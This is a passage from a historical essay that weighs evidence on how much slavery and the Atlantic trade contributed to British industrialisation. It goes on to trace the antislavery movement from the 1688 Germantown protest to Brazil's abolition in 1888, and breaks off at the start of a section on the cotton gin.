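Eric Williams was a Trinidadian historian who later became his country's first prime minister. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that profits from slavery helped finance British industry, and that mature industrial capitalism then helped destroy slavery. Historians call this the Williams thesis, and the dispute about wealth concerns its first half. British ships carried manufactured goods to Africa, captives to the Americas, and sugar and other crops back to Britain. Williams thought that merchants and planters put part of their profits from this triangular trade into the expensive new buildings and machinery that industry needed.

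Some slave owners did invest in British industry. Of the fifteen founders of the firm that built the Great Western Cotton Works in Bristol, eight later claimed compensation as slave owners and a ninth was a slave owner's son (Heblich, Redding and Voth, *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, 2023). But examples like this can't show whether British industry would have been short of money without slavery.

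Engerman (1972), in *The Slave Trade and British Capital Formation in the Eighteenth Century*, compared the total profits of the slave trade with national income and investment. He assumed that Britain would have had none of this profit without the trade. This was probably generous to Williams's argument, since merchants could have earned similar returns in other businesses. In one comparison, slave-trade profits around 1800 came to about a quarter of net investment in the cotton industry. That is a large sum, but it would have paid for a quarter of the industry's growth only if the traders had invested all their profits in cotton.

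The slave trade also seems to have been less profitable than people once thought. Engerman cites the historian Roger Anstey, who estimated that the average return between 1761 and 1807 was higher than the interest on government bonds but only about a quarter of an older figure of 30%. Harley (2013), in *Slavery, the British Atlantic Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, concludes that Williams's claim about slave-trade profits "has not stood up to critical evaluation".

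### Why the estimates differ

The slave trade was only one source of profit from slavery. A merchant profited once from selling a captive in Jamaica, but the planter who bought her profited from her work for the rest of her life. Solow (1985), in *Caribbean slavery and British growth*, defended Williams by looking beyond the trade to colonial slavery as a whole, arguing that it raised both British national income and the money available to invest.

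Conventional estimates put profits from slave trading at about 0.5% of British GDP. In 1993 Solow put profits from slaveholding at about 5% of GDP, or roughly 80% of all domestic investment, which implies that domestic investment was a little over 6% of GDP. Engerman had earlier put investment in industry alone at about 1% of national income. Slave-trading profits therefore look small as a share of GDP, but would be about half the size of industrial investment.

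| Profits counted | Share of GDP | Relative to all domestic investment | Relative to industrial investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trading only | 0.5% | 8% | 50% |
| Slaveholding | 5% | 80% | 500% |

The percentages are rough because they combine estimates by different people, but they help explain how two historians can both calculate correctly and still disagree. Digital History's *Historiography*, a teaching page, puts the combined profits of the slave trade and the West Indian plantations at just under 5% of national income, and concludes that slavery did not create a major share of the capital behind industrialisation. Solow took nearly the same figure for profits and compared it with the country's investment, finding that it was equal to four-fifths of the total.

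Neither comparison measures how much of their profit the owners invested. If they invested a fifth of Solow's 5%, the money would have equalled 16% of domestic investment, or all investment in industry. If they spent nearly everything on country houses and elections, they would have invested much less. Engerman cites the historian Patrick Richardson, who thought far more colonial money went on display and political ambition than on industry. Another historian, K. G. Davies, noted that any substantial flow of West Indian profits into industry came after emancipation, which would be too late to support Williams's argument.

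A still wider count includes wages as well as profits at every stage, from exporting cloth to Africa through to refining sugar and spinning American cotton in Britain. By the first decade of the nineteenth century, this activity was equivalent to about 11% of British GDP, up from about 3% a century earlier. That share is a good measure of how many livelihoods were tied to slavery, but it overstates what Britain gained, since most of those sailors, refiners and spinners would otherwise have found other work.

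Eltis and Engerman (2000), in *The Importance of Slavery and the Slave Trade to Industrializing Britain*, compared sugar with other British industries by the value each added and its links to the rest of the economy. They found that sugar and the slave trade were not especially large, and that their links did no more to encourage growth than those of other industries. This is a good reply to the claim that sugar was uniquely important, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that sugar was one of several middling industries that together drove growth.

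### Comparing places within Britain

National totals can't separate the effect of slavery from everything else that changed in Britain before 1833, so Heblich and colleagues compared places within England and Wales. They divided the area into 849 hexagons, each with a radius of about nine kilometres so that people could plausibly walk to work, and tested whether hexagons with more slave wealth had industrialised further.

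They located the wealth using records of compensation paid to slave owners. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it agreed to compensate the owners, who had to register the people they held. The payments came to £20 million, about 5% of GDP. Researchers at University College London later turned the files into a database with names, addresses and family histories, covering 25,000 people who received money for 425,000 enslaved people. The database works as a census of slave owners at a single moment, so it misses families who made a fortune from slavery and sold up before 1833.

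Places with more slave wealth had more cotton mills and a smaller share of workers in farming. This might only mean that prosperous places had more money to spend on plantations, so Heblich and colleagues used the weather at sea as a source of chance differences in slave wealth.

When the wind was poor, slave ships took longer to cross the Atlantic, drinking water ran out and disease spread. Ten more days at sea raised the death rate by 2.3 percentage points, or about eight deaths on a ship carrying 350 captives. These deaths cost the traders money and made them more likely to leave the business. Over a third of ship owners with below-median mortality continued trading after five voyages, compared with under a fifth of those with above-median mortality. Traders who stayed were more likely to later own plantations.

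Traders often raised money from family and friends at home, so the team used family trees to find where the traders' parents, grandparents and great-grandparents had lived. In the Lascelles family of Yorkshire, for example, three sons became slave traders and took part in 14 voyages between 1699 and 1736. By 1787 the family owned 27,000 acres in the Caribbean, and a descendant, the second Earl of Harewood, received £26,307 in compensation for 1,277 enslaved people.

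The team adjusted for how many traders' ancestors each place had. In effect, they compared places whose traders happened to have fewer captives die with places whose traders had more die. Property values did not differ significantly between the two groups in 1086 or 1334, long before England entered the slave trade. By the 1830s, the places whose traders had fewer captives die had more slave wealth and more industry. Doubling the number of enslaved people for whom local owners claimed compensation raised property values by about 17% and manufacturing's share of employment by 17 percentage points.

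This is much better evidence than a list of cotton manufacturers who owned slaves, but it has a weakness. A lucky trader could have invested his profits in a local mill without buying a plantation, and the method would then attribute the resulting growth to plantations. Heblich and colleagues checked places that had traders' ancestors but no slave owners in 1833, and found little sign of extra development there. Their main results also remained significant after they allowed for similarities between neighbouring places, the problem that weakened the study of household consumption in the mita districts.

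The size of the effect is harder to accept. Their estimate for manufacturing is nearly five times as large when they rely on chance differences as in a simple comparison of places. They suggest that the larger estimate mainly reflects small places with little capital of their own, where money from overseas made more difference. That is plausible, but it means such estimates do not describe Britain as a whole.

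A comparison of places can't give a national total, because some of the workers and money that made one town grow came from other towns. To estimate the total, the team built a mathematical model of the economy. In the model, farms use land and labour, and factories use capital and labour. Capital owners divide their money between local factories and overseas plantations, while workers move to wherever they will be better off. Plantations take money away from factories, but they also make saving more rewarding, so capital owners save more. In the long run, this extra saving outweighs the money that goes abroad. Most people invest close to home, so factories multiply near the slave owners.

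The compensation files do not record the yearly income from plantations, so Heblich and colleagues estimated it for their model. They assumed that compensation covered 40% of the market value of enslaved people, that a plantation was worth three times the market value of the people enslaved on it, and that it earned 10% of its value a year. Under these assumptions, £100 of compensation represents enslaved people with a market value of £250, a plantation worth £750 and a yearly income of £75. If plantations earned only 5%, the income would be half as much.

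They then compared Britain in 1833 with an imaginary Britain without access to slavery investments. The table shows how much higher or lower each kind of income was in the real Britain.

| | Whole economy | Most involved places | Least involved places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | +3.5% | +40.7% | −1.6% |
| Capital owners' income | +11.1% | +104.1% | −2.6% |
| Landowners' income | −0.9% | −7.2% | −0.1% |
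| British workers' welfare | +3.1% | +3.1% | +3.1% |

About 23% of the population lived in the most involved places and 68% in the least involved. Workers' gains are equal everywhere because, in the model, they can move until no place is better for them than another. The model does not subtract the harm to enslaved people, so these are gains to Britain and not to the world.

British GDP per person was growing at 0.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, so a gain of 3.5% equalled more than a decade of growth. Other reasonable values for the model's parameters give gains of between 1% and 4%. The model holds the prices of goods fixed, so it leaves out any benefit from cheaper sugar or raw cotton. But the 3.5% includes income that owners drew directly from their plantations, so not all of it came from faster industrialisation at home.

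Heblich and colleagues describe their answer as a middle ground in which slavery sped up industrialisation but was not essential to it. That seems right, though the exact figure depends heavily on the assumptions about plantation income. They first circulated the paper in 2022. By June 2026 the *Review of Economic Studies* had asked for revisions but had not accepted the paper, according to the page where they post it.

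### Customers, merchants and political power

Slavery could also have helped British industry through the Atlantic trade, which gave manufacturers customers, even if no planter invested in a factory. Berg and Hudson argued this in *Slavery, Atlantic trade and skills* (2021) against the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who had emphasised the skills of Britain's best artisans. They agreed that skills were vital, but thought Atlantic trade better explained when and in which regions industry grew. Africa and the Americas were fast-growing markets for textiles and metal goods, and Britain's position in them depended on the slave trade and the Caribbean plantations.

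Their 2023 book, *Slavery, Capitalism and the Industrial Revolution*, extends the argument to finance, technology and consumption. They argue that historians have underestimated slavery's role in industrialisation, in a passage quoted in IEA's *Book review* (2023), a critical review from a free-market think tank. They do not say that slavery caused industrialisation or was necessary for it, and they decline to put a percentage on its role. This caution makes the book harder to test as well as harder to refute.

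The historian Lawrence Goldman criticises the book *Slavery, Capitalism and the Industrial Revolution*, in a review of the same title, for leaving out comparisons. For example, plantations bought 132 steam engines, but British industry had more than 2,500 by 1800. He is right about steam engines, but not about cloth. Wright (2020), in *Tawney Lecture 2019*, finds that slave economies bought most of the cotton goods Britain exported in the eighteenth century.

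Harley tried to put an upper limit on how much these customers mattered. Exports were about 16% of national income in 1801, and about 55% of them went to Africa and the Americas. Britain would have lost 8 or 9% of its income if that trade had vanished and the people and equipment behind it had stood idle. But they would have been put to other uses, and if those were 25% less productive, the loss would have been only about 2%. Even this overstates the role of slavery, because nearly 60% of those exports went to the United States and British North America, where much of the demand did not depend on slavery.

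The economists Ronald Findlay and Kevin O'Rourke object that this kind of calculation compares two fixed states of the economy, so it cannot show whether trade made the economy grow. A large export market might have encouraged inventors, enlarged port cities and spread useful knowledge. Harley agrees that growth is the more interesting question, but he replies that nobody has a convincing way to measure these effects and still thinks the arithmetic is the right place to start. It does at least put the burden of proof on people who believe the unmeasured effects were large.

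His better argument is a comparison of empires. The French sugar islands were more productive than the British ones and had a similar population in about 1750. Spanish America had 10.5 million people, seven times as many as British America. Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried more captives than British ships did over the whole history of the trade, but Portugal did not industrialise early. Slave colonies alone therefore can't explain why Britain industrialised first.

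In Harley's view, Britain, unlike its rivals, had a large and fairly prosperous settler population in its northern mainland colonies that wanted manufactured goods. But these colonists earned much of the money for these goods by selling food, timber and shipping to the sugar islands. Harley thinks they would have bought about as much from Britain without slavery, but acknowledges that this is a conjecture. Wright notes that the British West Indies were the largest single market for goods from New England and the Middle Atlantic colonies between 1768 and 1772, which is a reason to doubt it.

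In 2005, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson proposed another explanation for the differences between empires. They argued that Atlantic trade, including the slave trade, enriched merchants, who then pressed for limits on royal power and more secure property. Merchants could succeed in England and the Netherlands, where monarchs were already fairly weak. In Spain and Portugal, the crown was strong enough to control the trade and keep much of the profit. If they are right, profit as a share of GDP is the wrong measure of the trade's importance, because even modest profits could change a country's politics when they went to merchants.

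*Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) estimates regional incomes where records are missing and finds that countries with Atlantic ports grew faster than the rest of Europe between 1300 and 1850. Most of the difference came from port regions in Britain and the Netherlands, while those in France, Spain and Portugal had no sustained growth. This supports the idea that Atlantic trade helped only some countries, but it does not show that political institutions were the reason. Britain also had cheap coal and high wages, for example, which gave its manufacturers more reason to invest in machines.

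The political changes that helped merchants did not help the people they sold. The Royal African Company lost its royal monopoly on English trade with West Africa after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 reduced the power of the crown. Private merchants took over, and British ships carried more than twice as many captives in the first half of the eighteenth century as in the second half of the seventeenth. Economists would count the end of a royal monopoly as an improvement in institutions, but by another standard it made them worse, because it removed a restriction on who could trade in people.

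### Why owners defended slavery even if Britain did not need it

Slavery could enrich slave owners without enriching the country. British planters couldn't compete with the French in the eighteenth century, and by the end of the 1720s Britain had stopped re-exporting sugar to the rest of Europe. High tariffs kept cheaper French sugar out of British shops, so British consumers subsidised the plantations. Taxpayers also paid for wars to defend the colonies and their trade. Berg and Hudson, quoted in the IEA's *Book review*, count seventy years of war between 1660 and 1815, mostly over trading rights and colonial possessions in the Atlantic. They add that Britain became the most heavily taxed country in Europe after the Netherlands.

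Some economic historians have concluded that Britain as a whole made no profit from its plantations. Others dispute this, and Heblich and colleagues' estimate points to a moderate gain. Either way, planters kept the profits, while millions of consumers and taxpayers each paid a small part of the cost. Planters therefore had much more reason to organise than the people who paid. Harley describes how wealthy planters bought seats in the House of Commons and worked with shippers, sugar refiners and manufacturers to protect the tariffs.

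A practice can therefore have powerful defenders without being essential to growth. In Heblich and colleagues' model, Britain without slavery would have reached the same income only about twelve years later, a short delay for a country to accept to avoid such a crime. But slavery had more than doubled the income of capital owners in the places most involved in it, and they were also the people best placed to lobby Parliament.

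When Parliament discussed the slave trade in 1788, merchants presented their own interests as the nation's, arguing that abolition would badly damage British manufacturing. James Penny, a Liverpool slave trader, predicted that his town's fall would be as rapid as its rise had been astounding. Penny may have believed this, and judging by the model, slavery mattered far more to places like Liverpool than to the country as a whole. But merchants could use an argument that was partly true of one port to persuade legislators that the whole economy depended on the slave trade.

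The opposite mistake is to conclude that the whole economy rested on slavery because many people profited from it. In *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy*, Wright (2022) notes that many businesses in the northern United States dealt with slaveholders and helped the domestic slave trade. He calls this complicity in a crime, but denies that the country's prosperity fundamentally derived from slavery. The same distinction applies to Britain, where thousands of families had money in slavery in 1833. Their wealth helps explain why slavery had lasted so long, whether or not British factories depended on slavery.

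## The rise of antislavery and whether abolition was inevitable, 1688 to 1888

In 1750 no government in Europe or the Americas was trying to end slavery, but by the end of 1888 it was illegal throughout the Americas. A few Europeans had condemned the African slave trade in print since the sixteenth century without stopping it. Later opponents built organisations that campaigned for decades, while enslaved people made slavery more costly and dangerous to maintain by running away and rebelling.

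### Quakers in Pennsylvania and Barbados

In 1688 four German members of the Society of Friends, or Quakers, wrote a protest in Germantown, near Philadelphia, against what they called the "traffick of men-body". They reminded their fellow Quakers that Europeans who saw a strange ship at sea feared that Turks would capture them and sell them as slaves. According to *Transcription of Germantown Friends' Protest Against Slavery, 1688*, the four men thought Christians who bought Africans behaved worse than the Turks, because they had heard that many of the captives were stolen. The protest eventually reached the Quakers' Yearly Meeting in Burlington, New Jersey. The National Park Service reports that the meeting voted not to take a stand for or against slavery.

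Quakers took almost ninety years to adopt the four men's position. They had no priests or official creed, so their leaders could not easily silence a member who attacked slavery. Critics could also point out that slavery required violence, which Quakers rejected, and that it made owners rich and proud. By the mid-eighteenth century many Quakers worried that they had become too much like their neighbours. As Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, giving up slaves became a kind of purity test. In 1776 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting told local meetings to expel members who refused.

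Barbados also had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century, but they never became significant abolitionists. Brown suggested to 80,000 Hours that they could not give up slavery without overturning their society. Quakers in Pennsylvania and the colonies around it could, in his view, because enslaved people there usually made up 5 to 10% of the population and did the same work as poor white people. If he is right, religious belief led to action only where people saw slavery up close but did not depend on it.

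Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher, argued that the Quaker position on slavery should apply to everyone. He sent pamphlets across the colonies and to England, and antislavery writers copied them for about twenty years. Wealthy Quakers in London agreed that slavery was wrong, which required very little of them, but at first they refused to lobby Parliament about it.

### The Somerset case and the American Revolution

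In 1771 James Somerset ran away from the owner who had brought him to England from America. The owner had him caught and put on a ship bound for Jamaica. Somerset's supporters took the case to court with the help of Granville Sharp, a government clerk who had been trying for years to get slavery in England declared illegal. In 1772 the judge, Lord Mansfield, ruled that English law did not allow a master to force a slave out of the country.

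Mansfield's ruling was narrower than Kaufmann and Pape suggest in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*. They say it automatically freed any slave who touched British soil, and many people at the time read it that way. The ruling still had a large practical effect. England had no law for recovering runaways, so an owner who could not ship a person abroad had little hold over them.

By then American colonists were quarrelling with Parliament over taxes. Parliament was supreme under the British constitution, so the colonists could not easily appeal to their rights as British subjects and appealed to natural rights instead. Benezet and other Quakers asked why these rights did not belong to enslaved Africans. British writers called the colonists hypocrites for demanding liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves.

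Brown stresses that neither side was proposing to free anyone. But both now treated slavery as somebody's fault, whereas most people had previously thought of it as the way the world worked. If slavery was shameful, people could gain a good reputation by opposing it. Brown calls this reputation "moral capital", and in the Revolution 250 Podcast's *Moral Capital* he traces the modern stigma of slaveholding directly to the politics of the Revolution.

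New ideas mattered too, and Brown now gives them more weight than he did in his book on the subject. In the mid-eighteenth century, for example, writers began to ridicule the Roman idea that enslaving prisoners of war was merciful. But the principle that all people are born free was as old as Justinian's textbook. In the 1770s, large numbers of politically active people found that principle useful for the first time.

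The first laws followed in places where slavery mattered least. In 1780 Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law that made the future children of enslaved women free but required them to serve their mothers' owners until age 28.

### The British campaign and the revolution in Saint-Domingue

In 1787 a mostly Quaker group founded a committee in London to abolish the slave trade. They targeted the trade rather than slavery itself because they expected slavery to decline once planters could no longer buy new captives. Thomas Clarkson, a Cambridge graduate in his twenties, travelled the country collecting evidence, and William Wilberforce led the cause in Parliament. The committee circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published an account of his life in 1789 that became one of the movement's most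 important books.

Abolitionists sent Parliament 102 petitions in 1788 and another 519 in 1791–92. The second set had about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men. Many more people signed than had voted for the Parliament that received the petitions.

The planters and merchants of the "West India interest" had fewer reliable votes in the House of Commons than their reputation suggests. Kaufmann and Pape put their core support at between twenty and thirty-six members in the years before 1807, while Wilberforce could count on about thirty. Both sides needed the conservative majority, which respected private property, valued the colonies and so tended to side with the planters. In 1792 the Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords shelved the bill. Britain went to war with revolutionary France the next year, and conservatives began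 to see any reform as a step towards revolution.

Meanwhile, enslaved people in Saint-Domingue had started to free themselves. In August 1791, three years after a court there acquitted the torturer Nicolas Le Jeune, enslaved people in the north of the colony rose together and burned the plantations. The colony was the richest in the Americas and held nearly half a million slaves. In 1793 French officials, facing Spanish and British attacks, proclaimed freedom to win the rebels' support. The government in Paris extended abolition to the other French colonies in 1794. British troops occupied part of Saint-Domingue until 1798 and maintained slavery there. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to retake the colony, but the formerly enslaved population and yellow fever destroyed it. Haiti declared independence in 1804, three years before Britain banned even the slave trade.

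The Haitian Revolution's effect on the British campaign is harder to judge. It frightened many members of Parliament and removed Britain's main competitor in sugar, which gave British planters a reason to expand. But it also showed how dangerous it was to keep bringing captives to islands where they far outnumbered the colonists. Once Napoleon restored slavery in other French colonies, opponents could no longer dismiss abolition as a French revolutionary idea.

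British abolitionists wanted much less than the Haitians had won. The Open University calls the Haitians the genuinely radical emancipators, in contrast to a British movement shaped by ideas of free trade and free labour. The contrast is fair at least to Wilberforce, who wrote in 1807 that slaves were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom, according to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*.

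Parliament acted because the government changed. The ministry that Lord Grenville and Charles James Fox formed in 1806 included several long-standing opponents of the slave trade. It first banned British traders from supplying enslaved people to recently captured colonies, then banned the whole British trade in 1807. Kaufmann and Pape think many conservatives accepted this because it made Parliament look responsive to the public and harmed their interests less than the alternatives. Ending the slave trade mostly affected people overseas, whereas giving more men the vote would have threatened the conservatives' own power.

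### Jamaica, Parliament and the £20 million

Slavery did not decline after 1807 as the abolitionists had hoped. They asked first for a register of slaves, to catch smugglers, and then for better treatment of the slaves. Planters had allies in the Tory governments of the 1820s and helped draft the rules meant to restrain them. Brown compares this to a modern industry writing its own regulations.

Shortly after Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, had planned a strike for wages, but it became an armed revolt. Troops and militia killed about 200 people, and courts sentenced more than 300 others to death. White colonists blamed the missionaries and destroyed Baptist and Methodist chapels. This outraged Dissenters, the British Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England. The Reform Act of 1832 made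 Dissenters much more powerful by giving the vote to many middle-class men, and they now made up an estimated 21% of the electorate. The West India interest fell to between twelve and nineteen committed members of the Commons.

Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, but when it took effect in August 1834 only children under six became fully free. The rest became "apprentices", who had to do most of a week's work for their former owners without pay, in some cases for up to six years. Protests by apprentices and British campaigners helped to end the arrangement in 1838, 150 years after the Germantown protest. Hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions against the slave trade by 1792, so for the last part of those 150 years the public had already recognised the wrong, but the people who profited from it could still obstruct a remedy.

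The act granted £20 million to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Brown points out that the owners saw emancipation as confiscation, and that other wealthy people worried that if Parliament could take slaves without payment, it might one day take land. Parliament therefore abolished this kind of property but kept the principle that owners should be paid for what they lost. Officials expected the payments to raise taxes by 4% for ten years, and the government did not finish repaying the money it borrowed until 2015.

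Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) concedes that in an ideal world the slaves would have received the money, but defends the payment to owners as the only practical and peaceful way to free them. Paying owners probably did make the law easier to pass, especially in the House of Lords. That does not explain why the freed people got nothing, or why they had to provide part of the owners' compensation through unpaid work. Unlike their former owners, they had no votes in Parliament.

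Haitians had to pay even more directly. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs to compensate the former colonists, in return for recognising Haiti's independence. France later reduced the sum, but Haitians spent generations paying off the debt and the loans they took out to meet it.

### Whether Britain acted against its own interests

The second half of the Williams thesis, that economic change helped end slavery, relied partly on the claim that the British West Indies were in decline by the time of abolition. The historian Seymour Drescher disputed this in *Econocide* (1977), and most specialists now agree with him. British ships carried about half of all captives crossing the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and the West Indies' share of British trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07. Jamaica was still Britain's most valuable colony in the region in 1805 (Petley, *The Royal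 Navy, the British Atlantic Empire and the Abolition*, 2015). In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in competing slave economies.

Kaufmann and Pape call Britain's campaign against the slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years.

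| Cost to Britain, 1808–67 | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Lost slave trade, including goods supplied to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Lost business shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

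The items actually add up to 1.95%, but the bigger problem is that they include business Britain might have had if it had kept slavery. Compensation and the suppression effort came to only 0.14% of national income a year, and most of the rest is this hypothetical business. Harley's point about the Atlantic trade also applies here, since merchants and sailors who left the slave trade could do other work. The true cost was therefore probably well below 1.78%, though still substantial.

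Kaufmann and Pape also disagree with Brown about how much ordinary supporters thought they were giving up. Brown describes antislavery as an easy cause for most people in Britain, because the consequences fell on other people overseas. Kaufmann and Pape reply that opponents constantly publicised the costs and that some supporters accepted them. In 1789, for example, 769 cutlery makers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. Both descriptions can be true, because a Sheffield cutler might lose customers while most people who signed petitions risked little more than higher sugar prices.

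The public would pay only so much, however. From 1835 to 1846, taxes on foreign sugar protected sugar grown by free workers in British colonies and cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. In 1846 Parliament voted to phase out that protection. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* finds that British consumers gained considerably from the extra trade with slave economies that followed. Yet in 1850 the Commons refused to withdraw the naval patrols off West Africa. According to Marginal Revolution, the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied votes on the patrols and found that members supported them mainly out of moral conviction.

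Supporters' motives were seldom purely humanitarian. Many Dissenters saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Church of England as parts of one corrupt system, and feared that God would punish the whole nation for slavery. Clarkson wanted to make a name for himself. Brown doesn't think such motives made anyone insincere, since people usually take up a cause because it fits with other things they care about. Brown, Kaufmann and Pape agree that moral conviction changed the law when it also became useful to people with power.

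### Anderson on power and moral judgement

John Newton captained slave ships in the 1750s and later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". He was already a devout Christian when he traded in slaves, and he had no scruples about it. He looked back on the trade with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses his life to introduce her account of how societies correct their moral mistakes.

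Anderson argues that because powerful people can impose rules on others, they come to believe the rules are acceptable to everyone. Arguing with them does little good, because the same bias affects how they judge the arguments. In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Anderson (2015) finds that even appeals to the Golden Rule had little effect on defenders of slavery in the United States. Such appeals had also failed to persuade the Quakers who shelved the Germantown protest.

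Opponents of slavery could be biased too. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson cites the French philosopher Condorcet, who wanted women to have equal rights at once but thought most slaves should wait decades for freedom. He feared that immediate emancipation would ruin slaveholders and the economy. This was a real difference between the two cases, but it also shows how much weight he gave to the slaveholders' losses.

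Anderson argues that people harmed by a rule can correct this bias by resisting the rule. Slaves in the American South kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south to be enslaved, which undercut slaveholders' claim that their slaves were happier than poor Northern workers. Resistance also made it harder for the powerful to carry on as usual. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) adds that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States won better terms of work than many white abolitionists would have given them.

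The theory that resistance by the oppressed drives moral progress fits Jamaica well, where the revolt of 1831 helped turn a stalled campaign into law within two years. As a general theory, it rests on too few cases, all of them about the same institution in the same period. Children and animals have gained legal protection without organising resistance. Enslaved people had also been resisting for centuries before 1787, so resistance alone cannot explain why abolition came when it did. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that resistance is most likely to change minds when people with political power already have reasons to listen.

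### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

Drawing on Brown's research, the philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. The main evidence is that the only lasting campaign to abolish slavery everywhere began among British and American Protestants in the eighteenth century. 80,000 Hours suggests that if abolition had been inevitable, other societies should have produced similar movements.

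This argument is weaker than it looks, because the Industrial Revolution also began only once, in the same country and at about the same time. If industrial society naturally turns against slavery, one would expect a single movement in Britain. Brown accepts that the timing is suggestive and thinks historians have not fully worked out how industrialization and antislavery are connected.

Arguments that abolition was inevitable usually start with economics. Machines can replace much of the hardest manual labour, and skilled workers are difficult to control by force. Brown replies that he knows of no slave society in the Americas where owners gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. Owners have also used slaves as soldiers, servants and officials, and exploited them sexually, and machines would not have ended all of these uses.

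In another version of the argument, people care more about freedom and fairness as they become richer and better educated. Brown rejects this outright, citing ancient Rome and the European empires of the late nineteenth century. Rome is a poor counterexample because it never industrialised. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union are much better ones. Both were industrial powers with educated populations, and both forced millions of people to work in the twentieth century.

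The most persuasive argument for a long-term economic cause of abolition is about politics. As more people gained the vote, as in Britain in 1832, power shifted towards those who were rich enough to take part in politics but did not own slaves. Brown concedes that he would look here if he had to argue for such a cause. But the United States gave the vote to most white men while slavery was still expanding there.

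Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that they were not inevitable. He thinks the unlikely step was creating an antislavery movement, and that once one existed it was much more likely to win. He also thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, there might still have been a movement, but a different one.

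No evidence can settle whether abolition was inevitable, because there is only one history to examine and the abolitions in it were not independent. After 1815, much of the Atlantic world abolished slavery following Britain's example or under its pressure, so these later abolitions cannot show what other countries would have done on their own. Brown says no country abolished slavery without British example or pressure, but that is wrong about Haiti, where the British army fought on the side of slavery. The evidence does rule out the view that slavery was already dying out by itself. Slavers carried about 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade between 1811 and 1850, after Britain and the United States had both banned the trade.

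### The end of slavery in Brazil

Many of those people went to Brazil, which had banned slave imports in 1831, largely to satisfy Britain. Brazilian officials then let traders land more than half a million captives illegally. British naval patrols captured about 1,600 slave ships over the whole campaign and freed some 150,000 people, but Gwee and Tan find that the patrols had at best a modest effect on the trade. In 1845 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, and in 1850 British warships attacked them in Brazilian ports. Brazil passed a new ban that year and enforced it.

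Slavery itself continued for another 38 years. Under a law of 1871, children born to enslaved women were free, but owners could make them work until they were 21. In 1881 boatmen in the northeastern province of Ceará refused to carry slaves out to ships that would take them south for sale, and the province abolished slavery in 1884. Enslaved people began to leave the coffee plantations of São Paulo in large numbers in 1887, and army officers asked the government not to use soldiers to hunt them. Planters were already bringing in Italian workers, and the provincial government paid for their passage.

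Brazil had very little industry when slavery ended there, so its own industrialisation can't explain abolition. British pressure had cut off the supply of new captives, and Brazil's enslaved population fell from about 1.5 million in 1872 to about 700,000 in 1887. On 13 May 1888 Princess Isabel, acting as regent for her father, signed a law freeing everyone still enslaved. The owners demanded compensation but received none, and the freed people received no land or money either.

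## Cotton, Indian removal and rubber: new demand in an age of antislavery, 1793 to 1913

While campaigners in Britain and the Americas worked to end slavery, two inventions made forced labour more profitable. Eli Whitney built his cotton gin in 1793, when Pennsylvania and most of New England had already begun to abolish slavery. John Dunlop patented an air-filled tyre in 1888, the year Brazil freed its last slaves, and within a few years companies in central Africa and the Amazon were forcing people to collect rubber. These cases are a more direct test of moral institutions than the conquest of the Americas, because the objections, the campaigns and much of the law against slavery existed before the new demand.

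### The gin, the mills and the plants

Cotton fibre grows attached to seeds, which workers must remove before spinning. A simple roller machine can squeeze out the smooth seeds of long-staple cotton, but in the United States this type grew well only near the coast. Short-staple cotton grew inland, but its fuzzy seeds clung to the fibre, and a worker needed several hours to clean a pound by hand, according to Prologue Magazine. Whitney's cotton gin used wire hooks on a turning drum to pull the fibre through gaps too narrow for the seeds. National Archives' *Patent for Cotton Gin (1794)* puts its output at up to fifty pounds a day. Growers objected to Whitney's fees and built their own copies.

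The gin would have been little use without buyers. British inventors had mechanised spinning over the previous thirty years, and the new mills wanted far more raw cotton than their existing suppliers could send. Planters also needed better plants, and *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) traces the most important ones to seeds that Walter Burling brought from Mexico City to Natchez, Mississippi, in 1806. Breeders crossed the Mexican cotton with local kinds to produce plants that were quicker to pick because their large bolls opened wide. Fibre rose from about a quarter of the weight of the picked cotton to as much as a third. One Mississippi planter thought the improved seed was almost as important as the gin.

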